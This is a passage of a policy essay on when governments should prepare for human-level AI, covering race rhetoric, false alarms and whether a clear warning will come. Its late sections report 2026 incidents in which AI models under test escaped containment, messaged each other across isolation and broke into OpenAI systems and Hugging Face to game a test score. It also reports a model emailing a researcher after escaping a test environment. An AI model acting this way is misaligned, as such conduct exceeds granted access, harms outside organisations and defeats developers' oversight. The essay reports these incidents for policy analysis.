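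Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose models that err in opposite directions and concluded that neither scenario should be ignored. The inputs were guesses from five to eight people, and they varied enough that using a different person's numbers could reverse the answer.

The probabilities would be different today. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave the years before 2050 about the same probability as the rest of the century. If the two scenarios are equally likely and the other inputs stay the same, work on the early scenario is more valuable in both models, by factors of 15 and 3. But the other inputs have probably changed too. Far more people now work on the safety of near-term systems, which reduces the value of adding another person.

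Saving resources for later also carries risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* lists the FTX Foundation among the funders with a crucial role in deciding how to spend money on AI safety. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

Some opportunities also disappear before AI can help with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a deal in which the United States and China each promise to share the benefits if they develop superintelligence first. While neither knows who will win, both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one has won, it has no reason to sign. Other preparations take a long time, and better AI might not speed them up much. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and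 politicians need time to learn enough about a subject to recognise good advice.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, argued in 2020 that planning for unlikely AI catastrophes is a modern version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because the penalty for wrongly doubting God's existence might be infinite. Etzioni objected that infinite stakes can justify anything. One could imagine a god who punishes Christians forever, and the same reasoning would then count against Christianity. He preferred to wait for "canaries", milestones that would give early warning of human-level AI.

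Daniel Kokotajlo replied that human-level AI may be unlikely to arrive soon, but is much more likely than many dangers people prepare for. People wear seat belts although they will probably not crash that day, and insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. He added that preparation could take many years, so it would be risky to wait for a milestone that might come only shortly before human-level AI.

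Kokotajlo is right that this is not a bet on a negligible probability. But AI preparation lacks the well-established benefits of seat belts and insurance. Engineers have measured how many deaths seat belts prevent, but nobody knows *e* for most preparations for human-level AI.

Pascal's problem arises when *P* × *e*, the chance that preparation makes the difference, is so small that only an enormous loss, *L*, could justify preparing. If that chance were one in a million, the loss would have to be a million times the extra cost of starting now. With a chance that small, nobody could reliably tell whether a preparation was more likely to help or to do harm, so Etzioni's charge would hold. Davidson's lowest estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 per cent. Even if early work would avert only a fiftieth of the loss, *P* × *e* is one in 5,000. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors routinely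 act on smaller chances.

Etzioni's charge also holds against anyone who says the stakes are so high that the probabilities do not matter. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that people can defend almost any extra safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. But the case for preparing does not require infinite stakes. Jones counts only people already alive and still finds that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk in most scenarios.

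Preparing for AI can be sensible and still look foolish afterwards. Cotton-Barratt considers a 1 per cent chance that AI comes soon. If it doesn't, people who know more by then will usually conclude that the chance was practically zero. It is hard to persuade someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time, so people may do less of it than they should.

### Preparations that depend on the date

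Because the date is so uncertain, Sarma and colleagues recommend separating "robust" measures, which are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, from those that make sense only on particular timelines. For governments, robust measures include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. They should remain useful even if a new kind of AI replaces today's systems, because they do not depend on one technical design.

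Robust measures often have a low *C*. If a team of AI specialists already justifies its cost by helping a government buy software and investigate fraud, starting early may cost nothing extra. Doing so is then worthwhile however small *P* is, and ministers do not have to agree on a forecast first.

However, it is hard to show that a measure is robust. Specialists who know only today's systems may be of little help with very different ones, and money spent on these specialists is not available for other things. A measure can also be useful in every scenario without being enough in any. A good testing team, for example, could tell a government that a model was dangerous, but the government would still need some way to respond.

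Sarma and colleagues give strict near-term safety requirements as an example of a measure that depends on short timelines. If transformative AI is decades away, such requirements could be a burden for years before they are needed. A wait-and-see approach to jobs also relies on a forecast, because it assumes that change will be slow enough for governments to react.

Job losses also illustrate the difference between lead time and warning time. A government would probably notice widespread losses fairly quickly, because it already collects employment figures. But according to Sarma and colleagues, it could need years of legislative and administrative work to make room in the budget for better unemployment insurance, expand retraining, and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. If the losses came within a year or two, the government would have time to understand the problem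 but not to build those systems.

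## What early attention to future AI costs

Starting early takes money, but critics usually object to its other effects. They say that attention to future AI distracts from the harm AI does now, leads governments to regulate before they know enough, and encourages countries to race each other. Forecasts may also speed up the progress they predict, and people may ignore later warnings if earlier ones don't come true. All of these would add to *C*, the extra cost of starting now, but most depend on what a government does once it is paying attention.

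### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Critics who agree point to harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments set up taskforces on frontier AI and draft risk templates for hypothetical systems, while the laws that protect workers and limit algorithmic surveillance fall further behind.

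Britain's House of Lords took a similar position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. But their committee would not rule out a catastrophe, and it noted the lack of early-warning indicators, which is a reason to monitor AI.

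Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

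The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower people's rating of its capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised that rating by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

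One result did look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who runs that many tests will find some differences by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

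The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can rate two problems eight out of ten, but a legislative committee with one free afternoon or a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Years of coverage might also have effects that five headlines do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

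The evidence about institutions is mostly examples. One argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. It also asks why more investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a partial test of whether attention to future risks displaces attention to present harms. Noema acknowledges that the order mentioned civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination, as well as safety. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, which was a loss both for people worried about present harms and for people worried about future ones. The test is only partial because nobody knows what the order would have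 contained if its drafters had never heard of existential risk.

Attention to future AI most plausibly distracts from current AI problems where a resource is fixed in the short run, such as the number of people in a ministry who understand AI. A government can reduce this distraction by choosing work that helps with both. For example, the same specialists can test a model for bias and for its ability to break into computers.

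### Rules that come too early

Sarma and colleagues give the case against putting too much weight on short timelines. They warn that large companies can comply with badly designed or premature rules more easily than start-ups can. A $2 million safety audit would take 10% of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 million a year, but only 0.01% from one that earns $20 billion. Rules that make it hard to publish models openly could also concentrate power in a few laboratories. Other rules could stop people from using AI for defence. For example, a rule against models that find software vulnerabilities would hinder engineers who want to fix those vulnerabilities.

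They probably worry most about research that never happens, because nobody can count it. That concern is fair, although economists can sometimes estimate such losses. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The law may still have been worth it, since the study did not try to value the privacy the law protected. But the study shows that a well-meant rule can prevent many small experiments even if nobody announces that they have given up.

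These costs come mainly from restrictions. A government that reads published research, buys access to models and tests them itself places almost no burden on developers. Requiring companies to report training runs or accidents imposes some compliance costs, though the government can exempt small firms. Preparation, such as training inspectors or modernising unemployment insurance, costs taxpayers money, but it doesn't restrict research.

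The opportunity cost of public money applies to watching, preparing and restricting alike.

An agency with a hundred inspectors will sometimes look for something to inspect, so a critic could say that the three are hard to keep apart in practice. But a government without any expertise may write worse rules when an accident forces it to act quickly. If the concern is bad regulation, hiring some people who understand the subject before an accident seems better than recruiting them afterwards.

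### Talk of a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of describing AI development as a race. Both the race and the description could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and the description could also help start a race.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) use the security dilemma, a concept from international relations, to explain how this could happen. One country invests in AI because it fears falling behind. Its rival sees the investment as a threat and invests too, which seems to confirm the first country's fear. Both end up less secure, even if neither wanted a race.

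Talk of an AI race has been useful to people with something to sell. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended that the United States set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025.

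China does not seem to be racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries and mentions neither. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a large state project would require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do aim for AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. A secret state programme is possible, though it would be hard to hide at the necessary scale.

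This evidence weakens both the argument for an American crash programme and the strongest form of Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning. He calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. American politicians and executives have talked about a race since 2017, and since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips. If talk were enough to start a race for AGI, China would probably have joined by now.

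The talk has had more visible effects in the United States. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Arbel and Tokson report that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to integrate AI into many of its systems and said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite pursue the goals people intend. The talk may have had some effect in China too. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

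A state-led AGI project would be a much stronger signal than a speech. China's leaders could dismiss a newspaper advertisement as lobbying, but they could hardly do the same with a programme that had a budget and a deadline. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and each side can influence what the other does. Supporters of a national project answer that waiting for cooperation is naive if the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance. Their argument depends on the winner being able to keep both its lead and control of its machines, and Rendall and colleagues think a race would make losing control more likely.

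The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a useful precedent. Politicians and analysts believed that the Soviet Union was building far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so America expanded its own programme. But Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 against a large build-up, and by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that they had only a handful of these missiles. The Soviet Union did build a large force during the 1960s, partly in response to the American one and probably also because it had backed down in the Cuban missile crisis.

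Better monitoring corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Monitoring can therefore reduce the risk of a race if the people doing it look at what a rival is building and not only at what it could build.

Attention to AGI bears some responsibility for talk of an AI race. Transformer describes how officials under Biden came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance, and how this belief shaped chip controls. But the race talk did not depend on that belief. It continued under Trump, even though one of his AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". By then, winning the race meant getting the world to use American technology.

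Rendall and colleagues also point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the danger of losing control of it, but will have little reason to attack a rival's data centres. Persuading them that it is close would make them take the danger more seriously, but it would also give them more reason to attack. It therefore matters whether a warning describes a danger that both countries share or a prize that one of them can win.

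### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years, and the pattern became known as Moore's law. Chip-making depends on many companies. A new generation of chips can't be made without machines that print finer circuits, and nobody wants to pay for those machines before the chips are ready. With a shared forecast, each company knew when the others expected to be finished. From the 1990s the American industry used Moore's law as the baseline for its official technology plans. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

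Published measures of AI progress could work in the same way. Suppose a chart shows that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every few months. A company below the line has a reason to spend more, and its investors have a reason to ask why it is behind. News of a success can have a similar effect even without a chart. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, which was released in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and moved their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

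This drawback is real, but public monitoring probably adds little to it. AI companies already watch each other closely, test each other's products on the day of release and advertise their own scores. An outside group that publishes a more accurate figure mostly helps people who could not have worked it out, such as legislators. The drawback is larger when monitors discover something the companies do not know, for example that a cheap technique greatly improves a model's ability to hack. In that case it would be sensible to tell the government and the developers of the affected software before publishing.

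A measure can also lose its value once companies aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent three years later. But when researchers removed one answer option from a question, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. Sarma and colleagues also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model in a public ranking that rewarded a pleasing conversational style.

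Monitors can limit this by publishing scores while keeping the questions private. They can also choose what to measure. If companies compete on whatever monitors rank, then regularly ranking how well they secure their models against theft, or how often their agents break rules, might direct that competition toward safety. Companies could game those measures too, and a misleading safety score might be worse than none.

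### False alarms

Some warnings will be wrong, and each wrong one may make the next less credible. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might use it to produce things like fake news. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had thought the caution absurd from the start, and for years afterwards people cited it as an example of hype.

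There are too few AI warnings to measure the effect of false alarms, but there is good data on tornadoes. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more often to miss fewer tornadoes, because the extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit.

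Later research was more reassuring. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed about 4,200 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. This survey relied on what people said, while the earlier study counted deaths and injuries. Together they suggest that false alarms can do harm but do not always make people ignore warnings.

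False alarms may damage the credibility of AI warnings more than that of tornado warnings, because people in tornado country already know that tornadoes exist. Someone who hears a false alarm about AGI may conclude that the whole subject is nonsense. But good evidence can restore credibility. Officials who might have remembered the warnings about GPT-2 still took Mythos Preview seriously.

Giving probabilities helps forecasters, but it does not remove the problem. Even if their 10 per cent warnings are perfectly calibrated, nine out of ten of the events will not happen, and few people track forecasts long enough to see that the probabilities were right. The public may also remember only the date. If 2027 passes quietly, many people will think that *AI 2027* was a failed prophecy, whatever probabilities it gave.

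The damage from a false alarm also depends on what people are told to do. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, so it is reasonable to do it even if only one warning in four is followed by a tornado. A government that responds to an AI warning by testing its emergency plans will lose little if the warning is false, but if it shuts down an industry for a year, it will find it much harder to get people to listen to the next warning.

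## Whether a clear warning will come in time

If a government could count on a clear warning several years before human-level AI, it could wait for that warning before spending money on preparation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, argued in 2017 that there is no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning that nothing short of AGI itself will convince everyone that the time has come to act.

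### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's argument starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room as it filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each person acts calm while watching the others, who look calm for the same reason.

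According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm solves this social problem. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it too, so people can leave without worrying about looking foolish.

He expects AI to show many signs of progress but give no clear warning, partly because of how people judge milestones. Nobody knows in advance which tasks require general intelligence, and the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be easier than they looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI. After any such result, a reasonable person can argue that the task was easier than expected.

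Yudkowsky also doubts that experts would notice AGI approaching in time. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. At one conference, he asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

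These examples are hand-picked, and Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast was wrong in the other direction. They show that an expert's sense of how soon a technology will arrive is poor evidence, but not that technologies usually arrive by surprise. In a well-known account of the conversation, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10 per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if you might die of it. Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, and he and Rabi disagreed about what to do with it.

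Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They can ask whether they would feel comfortable acting if everyone gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on the right response. If they would, other people's opinions were holding them back, not doubt about the date. This is a good test for an individual, but it is less fair to a government, which may need other people to agree before it can pass a law or sign a treaty.

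### Alarms are built

Katja Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes people slow to react to danger, but doubts that they need a fire alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms often fail to get people past their embarrassment. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant who sat among calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace suspects that alarms save lives mostly by waking people up. When people do leave, they often do so because a university or an employer insists, or because they can't stand the noise.

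People have acted on other dangers without a single moment when everyone agreed. In the 1970s a few biologists began to worry about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern spread despite opposition from other scientists, and researchers eventually met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. Several countries banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups of scientists had worried earlier. Concern about Covid rose and fell in waves, and people never agreed on how careful to be.

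These cases show that people can act on disputed evidence, but they are less reassuring about whether people will act quickly enough. Chemists published the first warning about CFCs in 1974, and governments signed the main treaty against them in 1987. That was probably soon enough, because the ozone layer thins slowly. In the first weeks of Covid, when infections could double every few days, concern built up in a similarly gradual way, and people died as a result. Grace concedes that this process does not obviously look adequate for AI.

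Grace points out that people design fire alarms. They decide how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone must do when they hear it. They do this long before any fire, when choosing a cautious rule does not make them look scared. If AI has no fire alarm, one reason is that nobody has made these decisions for AI. Authority can also work like an alarm. Grace suggests that Stephen Hawking's statement that AI was a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, because someone else had taken responsibility for judging the danger.

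### Etzioni's canaries

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because the birds collapsed from poisonous gas before people noticed it. In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who compared planning for AI catastrophes to Pascal's wager, named four achievements that could serve as canaries for AI. Once AI reaches one of them, he wrote, there will be "ample time" to design reliable off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He meant the list only as an illustration. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic method for identifying canaries, based on experts' judgements about which advances depend on which others.

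Conversation is the warning sign, or "canary", that AI has most clearly reached. Etzioni rejected the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person, because he thought a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. He proposed limited versions instead, such as talking to a voice assistant for a few minutes. When he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." He said a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would count as a canary, and chatbots have managed that since about 2023.

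AI systems can also pass for people, at least briefly. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges exchanged text messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36 per cent when it did not. They chose ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so five minutes is not a demanding test.

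Etzioni's question about the trophy came from a set of puzzles called Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a word like "it" refers to. A researcher on Yudkowsky's panel had correctly predicted that no AI would get 80 or 90 per cent of them right within two years. But in 2019, the year before Etzioni's article, researchers at his institute reported a score of about 90 per cent. They suspected that language models were exploiting statistical quirks in the puzzles, so they wrote harder ones. Yudkowsky expects this kind of argument after every milestone, and in this case it was probably correct.

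AI has already reached the second canary, human-level driving, by some definitions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found that the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles and show 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025.

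People can still argue about these numbers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception to the good results. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that crashes in Los Angeles tripled as Waymo added cars, but that the rate per mile fell. Etzioni thought companies should deploy limited self-driving cars once they reduced accidents, but that the canary would die only when machines could drive as well as people. Robotaxis still work only in areas their operators have chosen, whereas a competent person can drive almost anywhere.

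AI doctors are a similar case. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that the company published in *Science* in October 2026. An AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. This is much more than reading scans, which is all that Etzioni thought AI could do well in 2020. But he wanted an AI that could handle the whole range of a doctor's work, including surprises. The study does not show this, because simulated patients do not become confused, leave things out or refuse tests.

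Regulators still allow AI to do only a small part of that work. The same month, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), explains that the AI chooses from a short list of creams and similar products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Etzioni's criterion for this canary has not been met, though the Microsoft study suggests that AI is getting closer to meeting it.

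The remaining canary is a machine that frames its own learning problems. Etzioni's example was a teenager who wants to be independent, decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking is a weakness and practises it. Kokotajlo, who disagreed with most of Etzioni's article, agreed that this would be a real sign and did not expect it within ten years. Six years later, the evidence is mixed. The best models can now work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. But OpenAI's automated research intern still works on problems that people choose, and when Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, their methods fell far short of a recent one invented by humans.

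Whether there is "ample time", as Etzioni put it, depends on when human-level AI arrives. Counting from 2023, when the conversation canary may have died, governments would have 27 years if human-level AI comes in 2050, but less than five if AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues consider about as likely as not. Kokotajlo warned that a canary might die only shortly before human-level AI arrives. He compared waiting for a canary's death to refusing to fund pandemic preparation until a local outbreak is spreading fast.

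Another weakness of these warning signs, or "canaries", was that no government had agreed in advance to treat any of them as a signal to act. When chatbots became able to hold a conversation, nobody was obliged to start designing off-switches.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had tried to cut them off from the internet, but they gained access anyway, broke into some of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them score better on the test, and nobody had told them to do any of this. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

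OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the company's agents got into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how much this mattered, so they had the affected system repaired and testing resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face about six weeks after the team's observation. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who had attacked it, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

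Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

Anthropic then searched its own records, and by 9 September it had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google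 also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little of this should have surprised anyone. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful attacks, and Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following winter, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The breach drew little attention from policymakers. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment. A researcher, who was eating lunch in a park, had found out when the model emailed them. The details were deep in a 244-page document.

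According to the essay, the July incident had more effect because it made a good story and the company responsible stressed its importance. This fits Grace's point about authority. It also means a company can influence whether the public hears an alarm at all. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in, because the relevant laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

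### What people did about it

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs, restricted its test systems' internet access and put much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. It also paused work on another model, Astra, which had passed a critical threshold for hacking ability, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The pause cannot have lasted very long, because GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November.

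Commercial pressure continued after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later, Altman was in Washington to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defence against hackers. Many of them had just signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban models that anyone can download, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026).

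Politicians reacted within two weeks. On 3 August the leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee in the House of Representatives called Altman in for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

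On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. In the United States, proposals for mandatory testing were still under discussion.

### Was this the alarm?

Yudkowsky's fire alarm would be a sign that AGI is near, while the break-ins mainly showed that companies could not reliably contain or watch the models they already had. The break-ins also had some bearing on how near AGI is, since a model has to be very capable to carry them out. But when Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines that autumn, their main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

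People also disputed what the break-ins meant, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI simply failed to restrict its agents properly, and that journalists who panicked were repeating the industry's own story about how powerful its products are. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said that OpenAI's announcement was more public relations than apology. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out to Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off, and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

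The criticism of OpenAI's security is fair, but the incident is still important. If prisoners found a broken lock, told each other about it and robbed a house, the prison would be badly run, but what the prisoners did would still matter. Better security may not be enough either. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes its models find, but that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might think of.

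The incident did make concern more respectable. Republican attorneys general wrote about an AI that a company had "unleashed", and nobody seems to have thought they looked foolish. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's argument, in which people fail to react to signs of danger until the end. It better fits Grace's view that concern grows unevenly as evidence accumulates, with some people speaking up before others.

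But a fire alarm also prompts everyone to do the same thing, which is to leave the building. Responses after July 2026 varied. OpenAI improved its security, Nvidia's allies defended open models, and California went to court. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would focus on relatively trivial dangers. Breaking into a company is not trivial, but much of the official response treated it as a matter of negligence or consumer protection, which are narrower problems than losing control of a more capable system.

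His central claim has held so far, because no sign has yet persuaded nearly everyone that human-level AI is close and that a particular response is due. In the rule about when to start preparing, *P*, the chance that human-level AI comes with less warning than a preparation needs, should be higher if people are likely to keep arguing about the signs. A government that decided in 2017 to wait for a sign everybody accepted would still be waiting. If it had instead decided to act when an AI first did most of the work in a successful cyberattack, it would have started preparing by November 2025.

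## What to watch

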